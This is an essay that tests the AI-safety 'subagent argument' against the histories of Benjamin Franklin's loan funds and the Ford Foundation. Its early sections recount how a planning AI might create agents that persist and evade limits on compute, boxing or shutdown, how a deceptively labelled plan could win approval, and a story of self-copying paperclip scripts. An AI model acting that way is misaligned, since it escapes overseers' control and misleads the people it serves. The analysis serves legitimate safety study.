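# Founding firms and institutions as an analogy for agents built by AI planners

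## The argument that good plans build agents

People with a goal too large to achieve alone often found an organisation to pursue it, such as a company, charitable foundation or public agency. The founder supplies money, rules and a purpose, and other people run the organisation day to day. Many of these organisations outlive their founders, and some come to do things their founders never wanted.

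Writers on AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, expect something similar from software. Suppose someone asks an AI system that can only answer questions for the best plan to reach a goal. For many goals, including harmless ones, the best plan may include creating another system that acts without step-by-step direction, and people may then fail to control that system. This is the subagent argument. A subagent is an agent that a system creates, or leads people to create, as a means to some goal.

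The argument began as a thought experiment about machines that did not yet exist. The history of institutions provides centuries of evidence for testing it. People founded institutions to pursue goals and wrote down what they wanted from them, so the results can be compared with the founders' aims. That evidence supports some parts of the argument more than others.

### Five steps

The argument is scattered over a decade of essays and online discussions. Put in order, it has five steps.

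1. For an ambitious goal, creating an agent often works better than following a fixed list of instructions.
2. The agent's conduct departs from what the person who asked for the plan wanted.
3. The agent persists after the task is over.
4. The agent gathers power at other people's expense.
5. Controls that people placed on the creator do not reach what it creates.

An agent is seriously dangerous only if it departs from the request, persists after the job ends, and gathers power. One that departs from the request but stops when the job ends does limited damage, and one that lingers without gathering power mostly wastes money. The fifth step matters because it removes the obvious remedy of restricting the planner.

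The fourth step rests on the idea of an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with other goals. Money, influence and survival help with almost anything, so agents with very different aims might all pursue them. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the literature, leaves open the possibility that it holds only weakly, or not at all for the goals advanced AI is likely to have.

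### Why an agent can beat a list

A made-up case shows where the agent's advantage comes from. A retired teacher asks an AI planner how to bring salmon back to a river that old weirs have blocked for a century. The planner could answer with a list of twenty steps, such as finding out who owns the weirs, winning over the angling club, applying for permits, and hiring an engineer. Suppose each step independently has a 90% chance of going as planned, and the project needs all of them. The chance that all twenty go as planned is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The teacher will most likely get stuck partway through, with a list that no longer fits the facts.

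Or the planner could advise her to set up something that looks after the project, such as a trust with a paid manager, or an AI system with a budget and an email account. The same setbacks occur as with the list, but this agent notices them and tries something else. If it fixes four in five failures, each step succeeds 98% of the time and the whole project succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). A planner that only ranks plans by their chance of success can therefore recommend creating an agent without having that as a goal.

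The gain from building an agent depends on the length of the plan. With three steps, the list succeeds 73% of the time and the agent 94%, so a sensible person might do without the agent. Better foresight also narrows the gap. A planner that foresaw each step correctly 99% of the time would succeed 82% of the time on the longer plan with the list alone. The first step of the argument is therefore strongest for long plans in surroundings that the planner cannot predict well.

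A third option is for the teacher to do the repairs herself, going back to the planner whenever something breaks. This takes her time, which matters more for some tasks than others. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies a rule from computing called Amdahl's law, which says that if a human accounts for half the delay in a process, no improvement to the other half can make the whole more than twice as fast. That limit would be unacceptable for a stock-trading firm but not for a salmon project, where a patient teacher may do nearly as well as the trust. Gwern also argues for agents on the more general ground that methods that adjust as results come in tend to beat fixed ones. For example, a trial whose data are checked along the way can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design needs.

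The same numbers show how the first step leads to the second. If the agent might go off course altogether and ruin the project, the agent plan still beats the list unless the chance of that exceeds about 82%, the point at which the plan's 67% chance of success falls to the list's 12%. A planner that ranked plans only by their chance of success would therefore recommend the agent even if it were more likely than not to end up doing something else. The ranking would also leave out any harm to third parties along the way.

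### From tool AI to paperclips

The argument grew out of a dispute over whether an AI that only gives advice is safe. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He accused the institute of neglecting a distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the result for its user, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, and he expected advanced AI to work this way by default because nearly all software already did.

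In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered that a planner powerful enough to matter would look little like Google Maps. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least twenty moves, and fifteen more to find a program that solves any position in twenty. He argued that a planner that improved on human plans in general would have to do this kind of research and write its own code. Its reasoning would often be too long for anyone to check, and asking it for plans that people can understand would create another problem, because an explanation also affects the people who read it. Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner reports that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide,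 and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky also denied that software usually asks permission, since cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without consulting anyone.

Neither man had yet made the subagent argument, but Karnofsky had stated its main premise, that complex plans "usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was warning against releasing a powerful AI on the basis of a theory. The premise is equally a reason to put an agent in charge of a long project, since an agent on the spot supplies the feedback.

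In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued that "create an AI with these motivations" would come near the top of any list of plans, because the requester's resources include the AI itself. He added that a plan people would halt halfway does not achieve its goal, so a planner that predicts their reactions will rank it low. The top-ranked plans will be those that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. This gives a reason to expect persistence even from an agent with no interest in its own survival.

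Two years later, Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) made the sharper claim that for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", because good plans use the available resources as effectively as possible and the planner may be the cleverest of those resources. The plan need not be stated that way. It could be a complicated scheme that makes the planner an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the planner so often that it in effect acts through them. In the discussion under the post, Armstrong compared two versions of a plan that gives the planner resources and makes it an agent. The first is described honestly, and somebody objects in time. The second is labelled "How to give everyone a hug and a pony", and nobody objects until too late. A planner that ranks plans by success puts the second version first, so people end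 up deceived even though the planner did not intend to deceive them.

The argument drew some good replies. One reader pointed out that a tool told to make a million paperclips "and stop" would disobey if it created an agent that carried on. But "stop" may apply only to the planner's own computation, not to what the plan sets going, and it is hard to specify a goal that really limits a plan's effects. Another reader thought that a clever planner would avoid agents, because they are hard to predict, and would create obedient tools instead. The strength of this objection depends on how the planner weighs predictability. In the salmon example, the list would come out ahead only if unpredictability wrecked the project more than four times in five. A defender of the argument said that it certainly works in a toy set-up, but conceded that working out how far it applies to the real world was a much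 longer project.

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, retold the idea as a story about a much weaker planner. It is a GPT-like text predictor that has no memory between queries and can do roughly ten seconds' worth of human thought in each. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user reads the program and does not run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had: copies of the program write improved copies, one branch adds a shared database and shuts down the rest, and many scripts end up pursuing paperclips with coordination that the model alone never had.

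The model in this story needs no hidden motive to write an agent, because training made it good at producing answers that work, and a program that keeps trying things works well. Veedrac considers even the first short program an agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the next-best answer is a program that calls some other model.

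One reader of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it presented an intuition as an argument. That criticism is fair for the imagined takeover, in which each escalation happens because the author decides that it does. The short program has held up better, because programs that call a language model in a loop to pursue a goal are now a common way to build AI agents.

The outcome of the original dispute is less clear. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) withdrew part of his case. He had guessed that experts were calm about AI for good reasons, and that the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of them, but he had since concluded that no field had the relevant expertise. This doesn't affect his claim that tools are safer. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), members of an online forum disagreed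 about the dispute in hindsight. One thought that development was heading for agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. Another judged both sides wrong, because the new language models were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic".

That second verdict is out of date. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1*, a survey of AI agents in 2026, describes systems that break down goals on their own and work through them by repeated attempts. It also describes developers surrounding these agents with predefined automation wherever they need reliability, because the agents are often too unpredictable. So people have found that agents get more done, but also that they depart from what people wanted often enough to need safeguards. This supports a mild form of the first two steps. It is not yet a case of a planner proposing an agent, though, because people chose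 these agents themselves.

Researchers also continue to propose pure tools. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no lasting goals, builds theories of the world and answers questions with probabilities. The paper also discusses how the system might acquire agency, through deliberate modification or by accident, but the subagent argument applies even if it never does. If the teacher asked this system how likely each of her two plans was to succeed, it would truthfully answer 12% for the list and 67% for the trust, and she would found the trust.

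### Requester, planner and built agent

In that exchange, the teacher is the requester, who supplies the goal and receives or carries out the plan. The AI is the planner, which searches for the best way to achieve the goal, whether or not it has goals of its own. The trust is the built agent, a system that is created as a step in the plan and then pursues a goal without step-by-step direction.

Economists have long studied such relations in slightly different terms. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has some freedom in carrying it out and some private information. Agency loss is whatever the principal loses because the agent's aims or information differ from the principal's. Suppose a landlord hires a letting agent who earns a fee on every new tenancy and who alone knows how the tenants are getting on. The agent has little reason to persuade a good tenant to stay, and the rent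 the landlord misses between tenants is agency loss. In AI research, an "agent" is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether or not it works for somebody, and a built agent fits both meanings.

A founder is both requester and planner. A merchant who wants a hospital for his town and decides to endow one hands over his purpose once, to the hospital's governors. With an AI planner there are two handovers, from requester to planner and from planner to built agent, and agency loss can arise at each. We can learn little about the first handover from the history of institutions, because founders don't have to interpret someone else's request.

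This makes the evidence stronger as a warning than as reassurance. Founders know what they want and understand their own plans. If they still often lose control of what they create, there is no reason to expect better with an extra handover, unless AI planners are much better than people at building agents, for instance because they can copy themselves. If founders usually keep control, that is less reassuring than it seems, because the plan may already have gone wrong before anyone built anything.

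### Is a corporation a subagent?

Armstrong develops the steps about persistence and controls most fully in *The subagent problem is really hard*. An AI allowed only a certain number of computing cycles for a task can spend them creating a subagent with the same task and no such limit. Limits on energy fail in the same way, and so does confinement, since a boxed AI can stay in its box while it arranges for an unboxed copy. An off switch helps little once the subagents are running. Even an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to extend that motive to them.

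The natural fix is to forbid subagents, which requires defining them. Armstrong found this almost impossible. He asked whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate would count as a subagent. His best attempt defined subagents as reactive intelligences with planning abilities. If a meteor were heading for Earth, for example, they would notice and divert it, so an event that should have changed the future would change little. But he saw that a creator could get around any such definition by programming its subagents not to react in the forbidden way. He put more hope in methods that limit an AI's total influence on the world, through subagents or otherwise, though he doubted that they would be robust.

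A corporation qualifies as an agent under Armstrong's tentative definition because it reacts to events, plans, and finds another way to its goals when its surroundings change. One reader of *Tools want to become agents* had expected from the title that the post would be about how things made for a purpose, including "governments and businesses and their subsystems", tend to impede that purpose.

A commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* said that humans are trying to create subagents too, and that this is the whole problem of AI. He found it reassuring that people, who are powerful minds, have so far been unable to make subagents, because it suggests that power need not bring the ability. His reassurance conflicts with Armstrong's question. If a corporation counts as a subagent, people have made millions of them, and that experience bears directly on what a planner's creations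 might do, but if only an artificial mind counts, the experience is just an analogy. It is safer to treat it as an analogy, because a corporation consists of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press, while an agent made of software may contain nobody who can.

### What the cases can test

An analogy can at least show that something is possible. One foundation that abandoned its founder's aims despite a clear charter refutes the claim that clear charters always hold. A well-documented case can also suggest a mechanism, because letters, accounts and minutes record how the change came about, and one can then ask whether the same cause would operate in software. A fair sample of cases could even give a rough frequency. The frequency is the hardest of these to establish, because historians write about institutions that became famous or notorious and seldom about those that did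 their job and closed.

The cases below bear on different steps, and a case that supports one step may leave the others untouched.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Franklin's loan funds | Step 1: how fixed instructions fare over two hundred years |
| The Ford Foundation | Step 2: whether conduct departs from what the founders wanted |
| The American polio foundation | Step 3: whether an organisation persists after its task is done |
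| The East India Company | Step 4: whether a body with a commercial purpose gathers power at others' expense |
| International organisations that create further ones | Step 5: whether the creator's controls reach what it creates |
| OpenAI | Step 2 again: whether founders who expect a departure can prevent it |
| Evolution | Steps 1 and 2 from another side: a process without foresight that produced planners with aims of their own |

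## Franklin's two-hundred-year loan funds

Benjamin Franklin came closer than most founders to leaving a fixed list of instructions. In the *Codicil to his Will*, an addition he signed in June 1789, ten months before his death, he left £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, where he made his fortune. Two friends had lent him the money to set up his printing business, and he wanted other young craftsmen to have the same help. The cities were to lend the money for two hundred years on terms he set.

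A borrower had to be a married tradesman under twenty-five who had served an apprenticeship in the town. Two respectable citizens had to vouch for him and agree to repay the loan if he did not. He could borrow between £15 and £60 at 5% interest. Every year he paid the interest and a tenth of the principal, and the managers lent these payments to someone else. In Boston, the managers were the selectmen (the officials who ran the town) and the ministers of three churches, and Franklin expected them to work without pay. In Philadelphia, the city corporation managed the fund.

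After a hundred years each city would spend most of its fund on public works and go on lending the rest. After two hundred, the city and its state would divide the total and use it as they liked. The managers could set the size of each loan within limits, lend surplus money to neighbouring towns, and choose the public works, but Franklin gave them no power to change the interest rate or the kind of borrower. He admitted that the scheme might be "a vain fancy". He trusted that if difficulties arose, "expedients will be found to remove them", but did not say who should find them.

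### The forecast and the result

At 5% interest, £1,000 grows in a century to £1,000 × 1.05^100, or about £131,500. Franklin wrote £131,000. Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, found that a four-place table of logarithms gives roughly Franklin's figure, so a coarse table may explain the difference. After the first century the city would spend £100,000, leaving £31,000, which Franklin expected to reach £4,061,000 by the end of the second. That is exactly £31,000 × 131. The unrounded factor gives about £4.08 million.

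So his arithmetic was sound, but the forecast held only if all the money was always on loan, every borrower paid on schedule, and management cost nothing.

Each gift was worth $4,444 in American money. The table converts Franklin's forecast to dollars at the same rate and compares it with what the two funds held.

| Date | Forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
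| About 1837 | $39,800 | $24,300 | $23,600, if every debtor paid |
| About 1890, before the first payout | $582,000 | $391,000 | $100,000 |
| About 1990 | $18 million | $4.5 million | $2 million |

Boston's fund had grown to nearly $5 million by the time the courts settled who should have it. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the combined forecast for both cities at $36 million and the result at $6.5 million, a shortfall of 82%. Carosa (2017) gives smaller shortfalls of nearly 33% for Boston and almost 70% for Philadelphia. He seems to have converted Franklin's pounds at an exchange rate from around 1990, when a pound bought far fewer dollars than in 1790. The 1790 rate is fairer because the funds had held dollars from the start.

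A small difference in the rate of return makes a large difference over a hundred years. Boston's fund grew at about 4.6% a year in its first century, rather than the 5% Franklin had assumed, and ended up a third short of the sum he expected. In the second century, the part that stayed in the fund multiplied about 49 times, where Franklin had expected 131.

### Why the lending stopped

The scheme started well. In May 1791 alone, Boston's managers received loan applications from twenty-two young men in fourteen trades, among them bricklayers, hairdressers and tanners. According to HistoryNet, a bricklayer named Charles Wells borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston in 1831.

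Demand for the loans soon fell. The fullest history of the Boston fund is in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), a ruling by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. For the first few years nearly all the money was out on loan. The share had fallen below 6% by 1836 and below 1% by 1866, and the managers made their last loan to a tradesman in 1886. The court blamed the drop on changes in the economy, the decline of apprenticeship and the difficulty of finding sureties.

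Franklin had assumed that young men would go on learning a whole trade from a master and then open a shop, but factories needed people who could work one machine. In KALW's *Ben Franklin's effort to define America* (2022), the historian Michael Meyer recounts a union leader's argument in Boston's debate over the centennial money. The man said a shoe factory foreman would rather hire a beginner than a cobbler who could make the whole shoe, because the work now had seventeen steps. Boston's managers loosened the rules to accept applicants who were simply mechanics or meant to become mechanics, but this made little difference because few of these men planned to start their own businesses.

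The rule requiring sureties protected the fund's capital but also drove away the borrowers the fund was meant to help. Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reprints an 1836 letter from William Minot, the Boston fund's treasurer. Boston had made 91 loans since 1811, and sureties had paid some or all of the debt for at least 50 of them. People became reluctant to sign, and by 1836 the fund was making about one loan a year.

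Philadelphia's managers had the opposite problem, because they lent freely and did not collect. The same page reprints an 1837 report in which a city council committee counted 193 borrowers since the fund began. Of these, 112 still owed the fund money, and 19 of those had never paid anything, though some of the accounts were thirty-four years old. Fifty-eight of the bonds were perhaps too old to enforce in court. The committee saw no hope of full repayment.

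### Why Boston ended up with more

In 1837 the two funds were about equal on paper, but nearly all of Boston's money was on deposit with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, while Philadelphia's consisted largely of overdue debts. Minot wrote that the deposit earned about 5⅓% a year, slightly more than Franklin's borrowers paid. Boston's fund grew at 3.8% a year up to 1836 and at 5.2% from then until 1891. The later rate was faster than Franklin had forecast, because the managers had almost stopped making his loans. Philadelphia's fund grew at roughly 3%. According to HistoryNet, officials in Philadelphia also took large sums from it to cover public debt.

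*Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reports that Whitfield Bell, a historian who advised Philadelphia on the bequest, credited the gap to wiser investment in Boston. That explanation fits the nineteenth century but not the twentieth. Carosa notes that Boston's fund was five times the size of Philadelphia's in the early 1950s and only twice its size at the end. Figures in Appalachian State University's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* imply that Philadelphia kept about $39,000 after its first payout in 1907. Growing that sum to $2 million takes nearly 4.9% a year, very close to Franklin's rate. Boston managed about 4% after its own payout. Philadelphia fell behind mostly before 1890 and never had enough capital left to catch up.

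Franklin left detailed instructions, but their readers disagree about which city did what he wanted. He had two aims, to help young tradesmen and to build up a large gift for later generations, and he did not rank them because he assumed that the loans would achieve both. Once lending was no longer profitable, the managers had to choose. Boston's concentrated on the balance. Philadelphia's kept the money circulating, and Meyer thinks that they followed Franklin's wishes much better, although they finished with less than half as much. Yenawine judges that both cities failed, since neither kept the money continuously on loan. The Massachusetts court found that Franklin's intention to accumulate a gift was as important as his intention to lend.

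### Who could change the terms

After a founder dies, only others can amend his instructions. For the Franklin funds, that power lay mostly with the courts, which acted only when somebody sued.

Franklin's descendants were the first to sue. In 1890 they asked courts in both states for the money, arguing that the law did not allow a trust of this kind. According to a report in Utah Digital Newspapers, they also argued that the will could not be carried out because apprentices no longer existed. They lost in both states. Later lawsuits in Philadelphia widened the terms of the loans to let women borrow and to count occupations such as nursing and dentistry as trades.

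The next dispute in Boston was over who had the right to manage the fund. The town became a city in 1822 and no longer had selectmen, so the aldermen took their place as managers. According to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, the court removed the aldermen in 1904 because Franklin had not said what to do if the selectmen ceased to exist. The court then appointed new managers. The dispute had delayed the first payout, which the managers wanted to spend on a trade school to replace the vanished apprenticeships. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, matched the money, and the school opened in 1908, seventeen years after the payout was due.

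In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the trust early and give everything to this school. The trust's managers, by then a corporation called the Franklin Foundation that also ran the school, asked the court to approve, arguing that no version of the loan plan was practicable any more. The court refused. It held that only judges could decide whether a trust had achieved its purposes, and that Franklin's wish to leave a gift in 1991 did not depend on the loans. It also pointed out that the foundation had avoided the usual remedy, cy pres, which lets a court redirect a charitable gift whose terms have become unworkable to a similar purpose. Under cy pres, the foundation would have had to compete with other charities for the money.

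Updating a plan through the courts is slow and expensive, and for a small fund the cost could use up the gift. Massachusetts now has a shorter process for funds that are at least twenty years old and hold no more than $75,000, in which the attorney general can consent to a change.

### How the cities spent the last of it

By 1990 Franklin's restrictions had run out. About a quarter of each fund belonged to the city and the rest to the state, and either could spend its share on anything. Philadelphia first planned to put its $520,000 towards a concert with Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, the mayor appointed a panel under Bell, which chose to spend the money on grants for high school graduates who wanted to learn a craft or trade. The Philadelphia Foundation still runs that fund. Pennsylvania split its share between community foundations around the state and the Franklin Institute,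 a science museum in Philadelphia that had also received most of the 1907 payout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ben Franklin's Bequest Helps Students Pay for College* reported that one of these foundations was paying for technical scholarships. The foundation's president said that Franklin's preference for craftsmen had "served as sort of a clue".

In Boston the trade school claimed the money again and lost again. Nealon (1993) reported the ruling that nearly $5 million should go to the city and the state, and quoted a state lawyer who said that it would show donors "that their wishes will be carried out". The legislature then passed a law giving the money to the school. Franklin's terms allowed this by then, because he had left public bodies to decide what to do with the final sum.

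So most of the money went to a purpose Franklin would have recognised, even though by then no rule required it. His fame was probably a large part of the reason. Newspapers and scholars knew what he had wanted and complained when officials proposed something else, which few donors can count on two centuries later.

### Rules and discretion

The Franklin funds support the first step of the subagent argument, that an agent often beats fixed instructions. Boston's managers noticed that the loans were failing, moved the money, and beat the forecast rate for half a century. But they did so by using their discretion to drop one of Franklin's two aims, the kind of departure from the founder's request that the argument's second step predicts.

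Philadelphia's poor first century is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it seems, because the fund's managers did not follow the rules. The 1837 committee believed that with careful management the fund would have come close to the forecast for that date. Franklin's rules depended on unpaid officials, who had little reason to pursue borrowers for overdue instalments. This agency loss arose even though the rules left the officials almost no freedom, because strict terms limit what trustees may do without ensuring that they do the work.

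The rules held in other respects. They blocked the heirs and the first attempt to close the trust early, and the trust ended in 1991 as Franklin had specified. They held because an outside body with no claim on the money enforced them. That body could also relax the rules, so the plan could change without leaving the managers free to do as they liked. A wide mandate, such as the Ford Foundation's, lets trustees adapt much faster but gives a court much less to enforce.

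Whether such a fund is an agent depends on what counts as part of it. The codicil alone fails Armstrong's test of reacting and planning, because money and a set of terms cannot notice that apprentices have disappeared. The fund together with its managers passes, though only weakly at first, when the managers did little beyond approving loans and investing the rest of the money. It passes more clearly after 1908, when the managers had a corporation, a school and a payroll. Fifty years later, that corporation went to court to obtain the capital for its own school, although Franklin had never meant the managers to have that money.

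## The Ford Foundation after the Fords

The Ford Foundation began with almost no instructions. Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company and the only son of its founder, Henry Ford, set it up in Michigan in 1936 with a gift of $25,000. In the charter, quoted in the foundation's own history, he dedicated its resources to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", but named no cause, place or kind of recipient.

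The foundation has an endowment of $16 billion and gives away $500 million a year around the world. Many American conservatives regard it as the clearest case of a foundation that abandoned its founders' purposes. Its defenders, such as the law professor Fleishman (2018) in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II’s Foundation Resignation*, reply that the founders never stated any purposes.

### What the Fords wanted

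Tax was part of the motive. Financial History (2017) recounts that Congress had raised the top rate of estate tax to 45% in 1932 and to 70% by 1935. The Fords owned the whole company, and heirs who inherited it directly would have had to sell most of their shares to pay the tax. The family's solution was to give non-voting shares to the foundation, free of estate tax, and keep the few voting shares.

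Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947. Their bequests made the foundation the largest in the world, with 3,089,908 non-voting shares, or almost 90% of the company's stock. The family held all 172,645 voting shares, about one for every eighteen shares the foundation owned. Time reported in 1954 that the foundation valued its shares at $135 each, the figure used to settle Henry's estate. At that price, the foundation's holding was worth about $417 million.

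The founders had one definite aim that the charter left out, to keep the company in the family. Their charitable aims are harder to establish, and the best evidence is what they paid for. While the family ran the foundation, it worked in Michigan, and one of its larger early grants was $1.1 million in 1940 to a museum Henry had founded near Detroit. Capital Research Center's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018) cites an estimate that Henry gave away $37.6 million in his lifetime, about a third of his income. The largest sums went to the museum, the historical village beside it, and the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit.

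Henry Ford disliked organised giving. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Henry Ford and the Ford Foundation* quotes him writing in 1923 that human helpfulness becomes "a cold and clammy thing" once people systematise and professionalise it.

### How control passed to others

Edsel's eldest son, Henry Ford II, became president of the foundation in 1943, in his mid-twenties. In 1948 he signed a document renouncing the family's control, under which he and his brother Benson would have two votes on a board of sixteen. He later told a congressional committee that with so much money at stake, "it would hardly be right for one family to have the decision".

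Also in 1948, he asked H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, to lead a study of how the foundation should use its inheritance. The next year, Gaither's committee proposed an international organisation that would work to reduce poverty and promote democracy, peace and education. Its more specific suggestions, according to Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report*, included research for policy makers and exchanges of scholars and artists with other countries. The trustees approved the programme unanimously. All of it fell within the charter, though it bore little resemblance to what the Fords had funded until then.

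A programme of this kind needed professional staff. In 1950 the trustees appointed the first president from outside the family, Paul Hoffman, who had helped run the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. Under him the foundation opened an office in Delhi, and in 1953 the trustees moved its base to New York. By then the people who chose the grants worked far from Detroit and answered to a board that the family could not outvote.

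The foundation still depended on the company's dividends, which came to $86.6 million in 1950, and had no vote on their size. The trustees wanted to sell some of the stock and invest the proceeds elsewhere. But the New York Stock Exchange did not list non-voting shares, and giving votes to the buyers would end the family's sole control. The finance committee met almost twenty times in 1954 to look for a compromise. Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reports that under the final terms, investors would receive 60% of the votes. In return, the family's stake in the company grew by 1.74%, a paper gain of nearly $60 million. The sale raised $657.9 million in 1956. It was the largest offering of common stock up to that time, according to Goldman Sachs, which led it. By 1974 the foundation had sold the rest of its Ford shares.

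The foundation had protected the family's control of the company, but within twenty years its need for steadier income led the family to share that control with the public. Any organization that depends on one company's dividends has reason to want steadier income, whatever its mission, so this was an instrumental goal. It is a mild example because the family agreed to the sale and profited from it.

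Henry II gave up the chair in 1956 but remained a trustee for another twenty years, during which the programme kept changing. The Ford Foundation's timeline shows that civil rights groups received 2.5% of its annual giving in 1960 and 36.5% in 1968, when McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, was president.

The sharpest quarrel came in 1973, over the Henry Ford Hospital, which served poor patients in Detroit and was short of money. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit* draws its account from a family history. Benson Ford asked for help several times, and Bundy refused. When Henry II asked, Bundy told him that hospitals were not part of the programme. Henry II's wife Cristina reminded Bundy that the old man had left his fortune to the foundation instead of his own children. The hospital eventually received $100 million, which Bundy described as a "terminal" grant.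 Henry II compared the experience to pulling teeth. Another trustee thought it should have been hard, and asked whether any other hospital had received as much.

### The letter of 1976

Henry II resigned in December 1976 with a letter to his fellow trustees. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, by the historian Benjamin Soskis, quotes it at length. Henry II called the foundation "a creature of capitalism", which he thought would shock many professionals in philanthropy. He suggested that the system that had paid for the foundation "very probably is worth preserving", and asked the trustees to consider how to strengthen and improve it.

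The newspapers concentrated on the letter's remarks about capitalism, but Henry II also complained that the staff had turned inward and resisted outside ideas, and that the foundation was tackling as many problems as it had ten or fifteen years earlier, though its income had halved since then. He also praised its "magnificent record of achievement."

The letter changed little inside the foundation. Winfrey (1977), in *Mid life crisis at the Ford*, found that the staff had discussed it widely but reached no consensus, and that many officers thought Henry II should have stayed on the board if he felt so strongly. Bundy praised Henry II in the annual report for broadening the board, and told Winfrey that this had kept it from "doing only things that Henry Ford liked".

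Henry II had reached a similar view of the cause. In a 1973 interview that Fleishman quotes, he still thought well of Gaither's report and blamed himself for being naive when he was young: "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board". He gave up the power to correct the foundation while he agreed with it and so didn't need that power. Nobody had deceived him or seized control, but he had only one vote when he later came to disagree.

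### Whether this was drift

Judging whether an institution has drifted requires knowing what its founder intended, and the two camps partly agree about what the Fords intended. Fleishman argues that a foundation cannot logically depart from its donor's intent if the donor expressed none. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of mostly conservative donors that campaigns for donor intent, concedes that neither Henry nor Edsel left clear directives beyond the charter. Adam Meyerson, its president when Fleishman wrote, called the foundation one of the best examples of "donor neglect". The Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, counters that the fight over the hospital proves the family did have wishes.

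Fleishman reasons too quickly, because people can have purposes they never write down. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch* describes how the trustees of the Daniels Fund in Denver recovered such purposes. Bill Daniels, who made his money in cable television, died in 2000 without setting out the principles behind his giving, and the staff began to take the fund in other directions. The trustees spent five years studying his letters and 25 years of his gifts and interviewing people who knew him, then wrote what they learned into the bylaws.

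The same method applied to the Fords would suggest giving to museums, a hospital and causes in Michigan, and by that standard the foundation changed course in 1949. But Henry's remarks in 1923 count against any large professional foundation, even one that gave all its money to Detroit. A founder's conduct can show that he would have been surprised by what his foundation did, but it seldom shows what he would have chosen with far more money. The Ford Foundation's stock was worth about eleven times everything Henry gave away in his life.

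The trustees would have violated even this broad charter if they had paid the endowment to themselves or run the foundation as a business for private profit. The grants that came closest to violating it were political. One supported voter registration in Cleveland, which many people saw as an effort to elect Carl Stokes as mayor, and others went to former aides of Robert Kennedy after his assassination. Bundy told Winfrey that the foundation had explained these grants badly. But trustees who sincerely believe that a grant serves the public welfare are following the charter, and a court has almost no standard to enforce against them.

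How far the foundation departed from its founder's intent also depends on which Ford counts as the founder. Edsel signed the charter, Henry's fortune supplied the endowment, and Soskis thinks Henry II did perhaps more than anyone else to create the modern foundation. If Henry II counts, Gaither's programme was what the founder intended, and the departure came later and was smaller. If only Edsel and Henry count, their heir Henry II made the largest departure.

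Later managers can also reinterpret whatever a founder did write. In a 2015 essay, Darren Walker, then the foundation's president, quoted the "creature of capitalism" passage from Henry II's letter to support a new focus on inequality, arguing that reducing inequality is a way to improve capitalism. Henry II's grandson, Henry Ford III, joined the board in 2019, the first Ford to serve on it in over four decades. In the Ford Foundation's *Extending privilege featuring Valerie Rockefeller and Henry Ford III*, he says his grandfather would be extremely proud of the foundation's present work. Conservative donors read the same letter as a warning against that kind of work. Henry II died in 1987, so he cannot resolve the disagreement.

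### Loss or improvement

Critics point to how little the foundation gave Detroit. In 2005, according to the Capital Research Center, organisations in the city received $698,000 from the foundation, while those in Oakland, California, a smaller city, received nearly $5.4 million. No rule required the foundation to support Detroit, either then or later, but it has since returned, with $125 million towards the settlement that took the city out of bankruptcy and an office there since 2017.

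Defenders point to what the wider programme achieved. The foundation helped to pay for *Sesame Street*, for the research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly raised harvests in poor countries, and for the experiment in small loans that became the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. It would have done none of this if it had kept to Henry Ford's favourite causes. Some of his views were also not worth preserving. Even the Philanthropy Roundtable stresses that his newspaper ran antisemitic articles on its front page every week in the early 1920s.

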